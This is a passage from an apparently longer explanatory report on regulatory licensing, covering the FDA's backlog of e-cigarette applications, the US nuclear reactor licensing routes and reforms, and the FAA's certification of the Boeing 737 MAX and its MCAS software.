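After the deadline, companies applied for more than 18 million more products, and one company again accounted for most of them. The FDA (2023) reported that in February 2023 it turned away that company's applications, which covered about 17 million products and also lacked environmental assessments. Together, the two refusals covered about 83% of all the products companies had applied for.

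The FDA treats each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size as a separate e-cigarette liquid, so the count could reach 26 million even though nobody was making that many kinds of e-cigarette. A firm with 100 flavours can make 4,950 mixtures of two, which become 495,000 products if it offers each in ten strengths and ten sizes. Adding another product costs the firm very little, but the law requires the agency to judge each one.

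### The arithmetic of a backlog

If A applications arrive each year and reviewers decide D of them, the backlog grows by A − D a year. As long as A stays larger than D, the backlog has no upper limit.

The FDA was far behind from the start. By mid-January 2021, four months after the deadline, it had taken preliminary steps on about 29,000 of 4.8 million products. At that pace, it would have needed about 55 years to do the same for the rest. To decide 6.7 million applications in 180 days, it would have had to decide about 37,000 a day. Even at one hour each, the applications would have occupied about 3,700 people for a year. At the 20 hours that the agency once spent on clearing a medical device, they would have occupied about 74,000.

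Helix Innovations used the FDA's published data to work out what had happened by October 2021 to the applications of the previous two years:

| Outcome | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| FDA refused to accept them | 1,311,559 |
| FDA refused to file them | 5,089,883 |
| FDA granted or denied authorisation | 1,201,826 |
| Still pending | About 17 million |
| Total received | 25,378,715 |

The agency had therefore dealt with 7.6 million applications, 84% of them by refusing to start a scientific review, and had authorised three products. About 17 million applications remained. If it had kept granting or denying about 600,000 a year, it would have needed about 28 years to finish, even with no new applications.

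An authority in this position can reject applications in bulk, read them less closely, or let companies sell their products while they wait, and the FDA has done all three.

Most of the reduction in the backlog came from the single bulk refusal of 17 million applications. By Helix Innovations' own calculation, about 130,900 applications remained by March 2026, although its complaint refers elsewhere to a backlog of "millions". The FDA could refuse so many at once only because the applicant had left out a required assessment. The applicant was free to apply again, and if it had attached a passable assessment, the agency would have had to read further.

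Paperwork checks can also block serious applicants. Helix applied in June 2024 to sell new nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip. The FDA refused the applications 179 days later because they included an old version of an FDA form.

To get through the remaining applications faster, the FDA looked for one kind of evidence in those for flavoured products. It wanted a study showing that the flavour helped smokers quit or cut down more than a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette would. Its reviewers also did not read companies' marketing plans, including measures meant to keep the products away from children. By September 2021 the FDA had issued 132 denial orders covering more than 946,000 flavoured products, including Apple Crumble and Dr. Cola.

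The FDA took a long time to authorise the few products that passed. The health department's inspector general found that it had spent between 483 and 633 days on the scientific review of 15 authorised products, in addition to the earlier checks. The FDA met few of its 180-day deadlines, partly because staff thought them almost impossible to meet, and it had decided to count the 180 days only from the start of the scientific review. Altria's oldest pending applications, for 45 nicotine pouches, are more than six years old.

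### The Supreme Court and the test for flavours

Before the 2020 deadline, the FDA had suggested in guidance that companies would probably not need new long-term studies. Two makers of flavoured liquids argued that the agency then refused their applications for lacking that kind of evidence. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed and accused the FDA of a "surprise switcheroo", according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

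On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Court held that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position, but that the Fifth Circuit had to reconsider whether the agency's failure to read the marketing plans was a harmless mistake. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Justice Alito's statement that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". The FDA's long inaction therefore gave companies no right to keep selling.

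The Court left open whether the FDA should have consulted the public before it adopted the test for flavours. In August 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit held that it should have. The panel treated the test as a binding rule that the agency had made through individual refusals (LAW.co, *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA*, 2026). It cancelled the refusals in seven cases and sent the applications back. Other courts have sided with the FDA. The Ninth Circuit upheld a refusal nine days before the Fifth Circuit's ruling (Eslinger, *9th Circ. Backs FDA's Denial Of Fruit-, Candy-Flavored Vapes*, 2026), and the Fourth Circuit upheld one in a ruling reported on 30 November (Curley, *4th Circ. Won't Undo FDA Denial Of Flavored Vape Sales*, 2026).

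The dispute shows that an authority with a large backlog can decide quickly if it applies the same test to every applicant, but a court may then treat the test as a rule that needed public consultation, which can take years.

### The products that got through

By 28 August 2026 the FDA had authorised 48 e-cigarette products, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). The count includes devices and each type of pod separately. Companies had applied for about 540,000 products for every one authorised, mainly because of the two enormous filings.

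Until May 2026, all the authorised products were tobacco or menthol flavoured. That month the agency authorised mango and blueberry e-cigarettes made by Glas, a small Los Angeles company that had applied in 2021. According to *FDA Approval Of Fruit Flavoured Vapes Sparks Debate Over Benefits*, an Associated Press report published by NDTV, FDA scientists had authorised several Glas flavours in February, but a senior official who reported to Commissioner Makary blocked the decision. The agency reversed course in Makary's last full week in office, after months of appeals to President Trump from the vaping industry.

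The FDA's published explanation for Glas ran to six pages, compared with more than 90 for Juul's menthol products. Smokers who used Glas products were much more likely to switch completely, but the fruit flavours did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour. Other companies had failed for that reason. The agency reasoned that Glas did not have to show an added benefit from the fruit flavours because users must unlock each device with a phone app that checks their age.

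An effective age check would be a good reason to relax the test, since the FDA objects to sweet flavours because they attract children. However, the sequence of events makes it hard to tell how much the age check mattered and how much politics did. Makary's office had intervened against the company before the approval, and the industry had lobbied for it, so the agency was under pressure from both sides.

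### Selling without approval

The 2009 law covered only products made or derived from tobacco, so some makers of disposable e-cigarettes, including Puff Bar, switched to synthetic nicotine. In 2022 Congress extended the law to nicotine "from any source". Other makers later used chemicals similar to nicotine, which the new wording may not cover.

Most sellers of unauthorised e-cigarettes have no such argument and break the law. There is no reliable count of their share of the American market. Shop till data leave out most vape shops and websites, where unauthorised products are probably more common. In 2025 Altria told investors that flavoured disposables, most of which had evaded FDA review, made up more than 60% of the e-cigarette market. This estimate is plausible, but Altria has an interest in a high number because it owns NJOY, an authorised brand that loses sales to these products, and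 wants the government to act against them.

Enforcement has consisted mainly of warning letters, fines and seizures. The FDA has sought fines of about $20,000 from shops, an amount a busy shop might earn back by continuing to sell. In September 2025 the federal government announced its largest seizure of this kind, of 4.7 million unauthorised e-cigarettes in Chicago worth an estimated $86.5 million. American shops that scan products at the till were selling roughly 20 million e-cigarette units every four weeks in 2024, so the seizure equalled about a week of their sales. The FDA lacks basic information about many suppliers because only American manufacturers have to register with it. In June 2026 it proposed to close that gap.

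On 8 May 2026 the FDA narrowed its enforcement priorities. Its *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) says it generally does not intend to prioritise action against an e-cigarette or nicotine pouch whose application has passed the initial checks and is awaiting a decision. For flavours other than tobacco, the application must also contain the data needed to judge the product. The policy does not protect products with features likely to appeal to children, such as cartoon characters. The guidance states that all unauthorised products remain illegal, but that the FDA "lacks the resources to pursue enforcement against every product". Two days earlier, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS and Nicotine* (2026), the FDA's website still warned that a pending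 application gave no legal protection.

One sensible argument for the policy is that it lets the FDA concentrate on importers that have never applied, whose products are less likely to be acceptable than those of companies that have supplied real data. But in practice the policy turns prior approval into something close to a notification rule. A company can sell once its file is complete, whether or not its evidence is any good, and go on selling until the FDA refuses. If the review takes 500 days, a company with a poor product gets 500 days of sales. A longer backlog would give it more, so it has a reason to add to the backlog.

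Health groups sued over the policy in July 2026. They expect it to let thousands of unauthorised products enter the market and stay there, according to ACS CAN's *Holding FDA Accountable for Regulation of New Tobacco Products* (2026). The maker of Naked 100, a flavoured liquid, has asked to join the case to defend the policy (Capriel, *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*, 2026).

In September, Altria's subsidiaries sued over the delays. They want the court to strike down the FDA's 2021 rule on applications and to stop the agency from acting against any of their products whose application has been pending for more than 180 days. If they win, they will in effect be able to sell a product when the FDA doesn't rule on it in time, much as drug companies could under the 1938 law.

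### Teenagers and smokers

Vaping among teenagers has fallen sharply. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, a federal survey of middle and high school students, estimated about 5.4 million current users in 2019, 2.55 million in 2022 and 1.6 million in 2024. The FDA attributes part of the decline to enforcement.

Much of the fall came before the agency had refused any flavoured products, and the figure was already down to about 3.6 million in early 2020. By then Juul had withdrawn its most popular flavours under public and official pressure, Congress had raised the age for buying tobacco to 21, and an outbreak of lung injuries had frightened many users. The approval law may have contributed, since Juul hoped for authorisation and a reputation for selling to children would have hurt its chances.

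Early in 2020 the FDA prioritised enforcement against flavoured pods, and many teenagers switched to disposables in the same flavours, much as British drug users moved from shops to dealers. In the 2025 survey, among pupils who vaped, 66.3% mostly used disposables and only 12% used pods or cartridges. But total use kept falling despite the move to disposables.

The harm to smokers is harder to measure. Randomised trials have found that e-cigarettes with nicotine help more people quit than patches or gum do. In company studies of Juul's new device, 19.9% to 34.6% of smokers using the tobacco flavour had stopped smoking after six weeks, compared with 28.4% to 49.3% of those using menthol. Six weeks is a short time and some of these smokers would have quit anyway, but the better results for menthol support the manufacturers' claim that flavours matter to adults.

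The best-known evidence that restricting flavours increases smoking comes from state and local bans. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2023) compared shop sales in places with and without such bans, and estimated that people bought 12 to 15 more cigarettes for each small pod of e-liquid that went unsold because of a ban. Their data left out most vape shops and online sales, so some people may have kept vaping by buying there instead of going back to cigarettes.

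An FDA refusal also restricts access less than a local ban that shops obey, because a smoker who wants a mango e-cigarette can usually find an unauthorised one. Refusals have therefore probably driven fewer people back to cigarettes than the manufacturers fear, but they have protected fewer teenagers than the health groups hoped and left both smokers and teenagers using products that nobody has checked.

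## Nuclear reactor licensing

Licensing is far easier to enforce for nuclear reactors than for e-cigarettes, because the United States has only about 94 working power reactors and nobody could run one in secret for long. Few people evade nuclear licensing, so the arguments about it mostly concern its cost and the pressure on the regulator to approve more reactors faster.

### What needs a licence

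Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody in the United States may make, acquire, possess, use, import or export a reactor without a licence. The wording of *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), in the U.S. Code, is broad enough to cover someone who owns a reactor but never switches it on. Other parts of the Act require a licence for plutonium and enriched uranium, which fuel reactors.

Congress set only a loose standard for licensing nuclear reactors. An applicant must be equipped to meet the safety standards that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets by rule, and the NRC must refuse a licence that it thinks would endanger national security or public health and safety. A commercial licence lasts at most 40 years, though the NRC can renew it. Most of the detail is in the NRC's own rules, so a government that can change those rules can change which reactors the agency approves without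 Congress passing a new law.

### Three routes to a licence

On the oldest route, a company applies first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the company must file a safety analysis report that describes the proposed design and site, sets out possible accidents and explains how the plant would prevent or limit them. It must also submit an assessment of the plant's effects on the environment. NRC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, review the application. The NRC must hold a public hearing before it grants the permit, even if nobody objects. Anyone whose interests the plant may affect can ask to take part as a party.

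When the plant is nearly finished, the company files a final report on the design and applies for the operating licence. The NRC must find that the plant matches the application and meets the rules. At this stage it holds a hearing only if someone affected by the plant asks for one.

A company risks spending billions on a plant and then failing to get the second licence. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant, east of New York City, in the mid-1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion. The county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation, and the company did not get a full-power licence until 1989. By then it had agreed to give up the plant, which never went into commercial service.

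In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence for construction and operation. The applicant submits a nearly final design at the start and lists the inspections and tests that will show whether the finished plant matches it. The compulsory hearing takes place before construction. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC must give notice at least 180 days before the first fuel goes in, and people then have 60 days to ask for another hearing. To get one, they must show that the plant fails, or will fail, one of the agreed tests, and explain why this matters for safety.

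The combined licence removes most of the risk that Shoreham's owners faced, but it makes changes harder. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, points out that developers must follow the licensed design strictly, which can hamper those who need to alter it during construction. Design changes can also disrupt the application. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in 2006, and a major revision followed a year later. According to Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*, the companies planning to build it at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the Summer plant in South Carolina had to amend their applications each time the certified design changed.

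The newest route, an optional rule called Part 53, opened on 29 April 2026 and applies to any reactor technology. The NRC had written its older rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to ask for exemptions from requirements that did not suit their designs. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 drops the fixed list of general design criteria. Applicants must instead work out what could go wrong with their own reactor, including equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards, and show that the plant would remain safe enough. The rule also allows a company to load fuel at the factory and, if it can justify the choice, to propose a site in a more populated area.

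Part 53 avoids the usual trouble with lists, but the applicant now has a larger role in deciding which accidents matter. The NRC therefore needs reviewers who can notice an accident the applicant has left out.

The review times below are 2021 NRC estimates for a high-quality application, reported by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which promotes advanced reactors. They exclude construction.

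| Route | What the company files | When people can object | Estimated review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit, then operating licence | A preliminary design, then the final one | At a compulsory hearing before construction, and on request before operation | 6 to 7 years for both steps |
| Combined licence | A nearly final design and a list of tests | At a compulsory hearing before construction, and before start-up if a test is not met | 3 to 4 years |
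| Part 53 | Either of the above, with the applicant's own analysis of the risks | As for the route it follows | Too new for a record |

Objectors must work faster in proceedings that open from 3 December 2026, because most contested hearings on new reactors must finish within 18 months, with limits of 12 and six months for simpler cases. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that a hearing will begin soon after the agency admits an objection, instead of waiting for staff to finish their technical review. Objectors may therefore have to argue their case before seeing the staff's full findings. In response to some complaints about its draft, the NRC dropped a plan to make objectors argue the merits before it had ruled on whether to admit their objection, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

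### Why few people evade the law

A power reactor needs a large site, specialised parts and a way to get rid of heat. A large plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity releases roughly 2,000 megawatts of heat into a river, the sea or the air. An operator could not hide that much heat from neighbours or satellites.

The fuel is an even better point of control. Most reactors need uranium with a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and only a few companies and governments can enrich it. Many new designs need uranium enriched to almost 20%, which is so scarce that in 2025 the Department of Energy was choosing which developers would get some. If the NRC revokes a licence, it can immediately take back the fuel, whereas a shop that loses its right to sell e-cigarettes still has its stock.

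Other countries' access is also conditional. Before the NRC allows the export of parts or materials that could help someone make a bomb, it must find that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, will apply safeguards. These require a country to keep accounts of its nuclear material, which inspectors check with visits, cameras and seals. The buyer may not use the goods for nuclear explosives and needs American consent to pass them to another country. Advocates of AI licensing hope that computing power, like nuclear material, could be an input that is scarce and hard to hide.

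The high cost of an application also protects the NRC from the kind of flood that hit the FDA.

These controls work best against companies. Syria built a facility in its eastern desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, and the agency's inspectors did not know about it until after Israeli aircraft destroyed it in 2007.

A company cannot hide a reactor, but it can argue that the reactor does not need a licence. The Atomic Energy Act covers equipment that uses nuclear material in amounts significant for national security, or in a way that could affect public health and safety. In December 2024, Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a developer of small reactors, sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, arguing that some reactors are too small and safe to fit this definition. If they won, the smallest reactors could be exempt from federal licensing.

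### Reactors that need no NRC licence

The Act exempts some reactors that the government builds for itself. The military can make and use its own reactors without a licence. Contractors need no licence for a facility they build or run "under contract with and for the account of" the Atomic Energy Commission. The Department of Energy has since taken the Commission's place in this clause.

The government's record of regulating itself is mixed. The US Navy has operated reactors since the 1950s and, by its own account, has never had a reactor accident. A small Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961 and killed its three operators. At Hanford in Washington State, where the government made plutonium for weapons, contractors polluted the soil and groundwater so badly that the clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Navy had strong reasons to be careful, because its crews live beside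 the reactors and an accident could close foreign ports to its ships. At Hanford the harm fell largely on people outside the programme, and secrecy kept them from complaining.

In May 2025 President Trump used the exemption to open a new route for private companies. The White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025) records his finding that advanced test reactors fall under the Department of Energy if the department has sufficient control over them and they produce no commercial electricity. He ordered the department to approve at least three such reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of achieving criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in each by 4 July 2026. According to Power Magazine, private developers would build and operate them with private funding and permits from the department.

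Trump's reading of the law is open to challenge. Under a 1974 law, the NRC licenses reactors that the department uses to demonstrate that a design is suitable for commercial use. The companies in the programme hope to sell their reactors, so their tests could easily be seen as demonstrations of this kind. The order instead classes the tests as research into whether the technology works at all. The exemption depended on the purpose of the reactors, and the president, who wanted them built quickly, decided what that purpose was.

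The order also gives the department's officials conflicting jobs, because those who can approve or oppose an application must join a team that helps the applicant. Each of them reports directly to the energy secretary. National Public Radio reported in January 2026 that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety and security requirements for these reactors and shared the new versions with companies without publishing them.

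Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026). The department describes at least two of the tests as "zero-power", meaning the chain reaction produced almost no heat. Such tests are fairly safe and can confirm calculations about a reactor's core, but they provide little evidence of whether the cooling would work at full power.

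In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use results from Energy and Defense Department projects when they apply for commercial licences. Applicants must still explain how the commercial plant differs from the one the government tested. The rule could matter well beyond the four test reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion in August to five companies that will build small reactors at military bases.

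Opponents of the rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics worried about classified data and the departments' different standards for risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.

Results from a reactor that has run are better evidence than a computer model, so the rule is reasonable if NRC staff are free to question the other departments' results. They may not be. E&E News reported in July 2025 that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had told NRC leaders at a meeting to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the two departments had tested. The report relied on three unnamed people who knew about the meeting.

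### How much regulation adds to the cost

American reactors became much more expensive from the late 1960s, even after adjusting for inflation, and researchers disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collects costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. It uses the "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. This cost nearly tripled for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972, even among those finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Plants still under construction at the time generally cost even more. In South Korea, which built similar plants one after another, costs fell slowly. South Korea also licenses its reactors, so the need for a licence cannot by itself explain the American increase.

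Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the price of a plant that takes a long time to build. If spending is spread evenly and interest is 8%, a plant with an overnight cost of $6 billion would cost about $7.4 billion if it took five years to build and $10.1 billion if it took 12. They also objected that the favourable South Korean figures had not been independently audited. Lovering and her co-authors defended overnight cost as the fairer way to compare construction across countries and periods. Overnight cost is useful for studying how efficiently people build, but misleading as a guide to what a buyer pays.

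Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, blamed regulation for most of the increase in plant costs. He argued in 1990 that tighter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation. The most expensive rules were probably those that changed during construction, because builders had to redesign and replace work they had already done.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke costs down item by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* and found a wider range of causes. Expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. In recent projects, workers were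 up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

These findings make it hard to believe that regulation caused nearly all of the increase. But some of the extra supervisors and engineers were probably there to prove that the work met the rules, so regulation also explains some of the non-hardware costs. Regulation's share of the increase is probably substantial, but nobody can measure it precisely without knowing how those people spent their time.

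NuScale, an Oregon company, reported spending more than $500 million and two million hours of labour to prepare its application for a small reactor. It applied at the end of 2016, and the certification took effect in 2023. Most of this money did not go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office estimated that designing and certifying a new reactor could cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including $50 million to $75 million in agency fees. The rest pays for engineering and testing, some of which a careful developer would do anyway.

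### Licensing delay and construction failure

NuScale got its certification, but its first customers cancelled their project in November 2023. The estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and too few local utilities had signed up for the power.

The Vogtle and Summer projects also went over budget after they were licensed. The NRC approved both in early 2012, after reviews of about four years. According to *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, Summer's owners abandoned its two new reactors after spending nearly $10 billion. Vogtle's cost more than doubled from the original estimate of $14 billion, and its two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Builders had started work before the detailed design was complete, and they had trouble with prefabricated sections. Westinghouse,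 which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. Licensing contributed to these problems because some changes needed the NRC's consent, but a faster review before 2012 would not have prevented them.

A delay costs a company more when it has already spent more. If a company has spent $500 million on its application and pays 8% interest, an extra year of review costs it about $40 million. If it has finished a $6 billion plant and is waiting for permission to run it, a year's delay costs $480 million at the same rate. A regulator could therefore save companies more by settling the rules early and not changing them during construction than by cutting a year from the first review.

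High costs also harm people outside the industry. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal. If needless rules made some safe plants too expensive to build, some people died from coal smoke. Nobody can identify them, just as nobody can identify the patients who never got a useful drug.

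### The 1974 split

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage the nuclear industry and protect the public from it. Its handling of a study of reactor accidents shows how these duties conflicted. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s, based on larger reactors, put the figure at 45,000. The commission did not release the update until 1973, under legal pressure. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its own scientists testified that they doubted its emergency cooling standards.

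Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. New Atlas' *US approves first next-gen nuclear reactor in a decade* describes the NRC's mandate as primarily safety, with little role in promoting nuclear power.

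President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded in 1979 that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected wider safety questions. It also saw signs that the old promotional outlook had survived the split. In later decades the main complaint was that the NRC was too cautious. Like the FDA, the NRC has good reason to be cautious, since it is responsible only for safety and gets no credit for the electricity that a new plant supplies.

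### Reform by deadline

Congress tried to correct this with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to work efficiently and not to unnecessarily limit the use or benefits of nuclear energy. The act also called for faster reviews of new reactors.

Trump went much further in May 2025. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) gave the agency 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors and a year to decide on extensions for existing ones. The agency must also weigh nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security, and reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. Trump ordered it to cut its staff, though its licensing teams could grow, and to shrink its safety advisory committee to the legal minimum.

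Caps on fees are meant to enforce the deadlines. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which Trump blamed for slow reviews. The order limits what it can bill if it runs late. But unlike a new drug under the 1938 Act, a reactor does not become lawful when the regulator misses its deadline. The NRC can also meet a deadline by refusing an application, so deadlines help weak applicants less than it might seem. The more likely danger is that reviewers will approve a doubtful design because refusing it would take longer to justify or would displease their superiors.

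It is reasonable to ask the agency to consider the benefits of nuclear power, since the alternatives also kill people. But an agency that must both protect the public and help the industry grow has something like the old commission's double role. This makes its independence from the White House more important, and that independence has weakened. When Trump signed the order, officials said it would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later he fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

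NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people and that interns and fellows would replace them, FedScoop reported. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs. In November the agency narrowed the role of its safety advisory committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

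The pace of licensing has increased. The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026:

- In March it approved TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) reports that the company applied in March 2024 and that staff finished the technical review nine months sooner than they had first estimated.
- By the end of September it had approved a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a review of 14 months, according to the NRC (2026).
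- On 10 November it approved four gas-cooled reactors at a chemical site in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) notes that the country had not permitted a reactor of this type for nearly 60 years.

These reviews were much faster than the 2021 estimates, even after allowing for a construction permit being only half of the older route. Trump's order does not fully explain the speed, because the Kemmerer review began a year before he signed it. A quick review is not necessarily careless, and the commissioners approved Kemmerer unanimously.

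The permits do not settle whether the reactors will be safe or affordable. The NRC stressed that its Kemmerer decision did not approve the design. TerraPower expects to finish construction in early 2031 and will then need an operating licence. The NRC's reviewers will face a company that has already spent billions, as they did at Shoreham. At Clinch River, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had a permit but had not announced when it would start building, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*.

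## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner before an airline can fly it. Like the NRC, it relies on the applicant for information about a complicated machine, but it also leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. In 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding a piece of flight-control software that played a central part in two crashes, which killed 346 people.

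### New designs and amended ones

An airliner needs three approvals. A type certificate covers the design, and a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies of it. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

A manufacturer that changes an existing model can ask the FAA to amend the old type certificate instead of applying for a new one. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes the rules. The company must show that the parts it has changed, and any parts affected by those changes, meet current safety rules. The rest of the aircraft can stay under older rules. The FAA can excuse even a changed part if meeting the latest rule would add little to safety or be impractical.

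The first 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. The FAA allowed exceptions to about 40 regulations. It also let Boeing leave out a modern alerting system, which ranks warnings for the pilots when several things go wrong at once, because adding one to such an old design would have been expensive.

An amended certificate also made the aircraft easier to sell, because pilots of the previous 737 might be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

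The rule on changed parts had a gap somewhat like the one in the test for medical devices that resemble older ones. The MAX kept the previous model's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The new software relied on these sensors, but the review did not cover them because nothing new on the aircraft affected them. The Joint Authorities panel recommended that reviews also cover anything that can affect a change.

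A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the MAX would have been no safer if Boeing had applied for a new certificate. That may be right, since the same engineers would probably have made the same assumptions. But a review of the whole aircraft would have had a better chance of identifying the link between the sensors and the software.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

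Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people and companies. A unit of Boeing employees checks on the FAA's behalf that Boeing's designs and aircraft meet the rules. Boeing pays these employees and controls their careers.

About 1,500 people worked in this unit, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA at first let the unit accept about 40% of the plans for certifying the MAX and handed over more as the project went on, including safety documents on the new software.

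In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also required these employees to try to resolve problems within the unit before taking them to the FAA's engineers.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack they generated extra lift, which tended to push the nose up. The FAA's rules require that a pilot feel increasing resistance in the control column as the nose rises towards a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. The MAX risked failing this requirement in tight, high-speed turns, which test pilots fly but airline pilots almost never do.

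Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had already used a version on a military tanker. On the MAX, MCAS originally acted only when the angle of attack and the forces of the turn were both unusually high, and could move the stabiliser by no more than about 0.6 degrees at a time.

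Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger MCAS to correct this. The tail has less effect at low speed, so the new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. Boeing also removed the turning-force condition for activating MCAS, because a low-speed stall can happen in straight flight. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to trigger MCAS, even though the aircraft had two sensors.

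Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger version of MCAS. He later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### What the safety analysis assumed

Boeing treated the pilots as the main protection against a false activation of MCAS. It assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds, a figure from FAA guidance for test flights that allows one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it just over one degree, which a pilot could easily correct. In ten seconds, it would reach its limit of 2.5 degrees.

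In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which fault is coming.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully undo each one. If they undid only part of each, the errors would add up.

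The company counted the rarity of some flight conditions in its favour too. A failure that it classed as "hazardous" had to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant conditions:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

With this discount, a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing would still have passed.

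The panel noted that the industry does not normally use the discount this way. In both crashes, MCAS went wrong during the climb after take-off, which is part of every flight.

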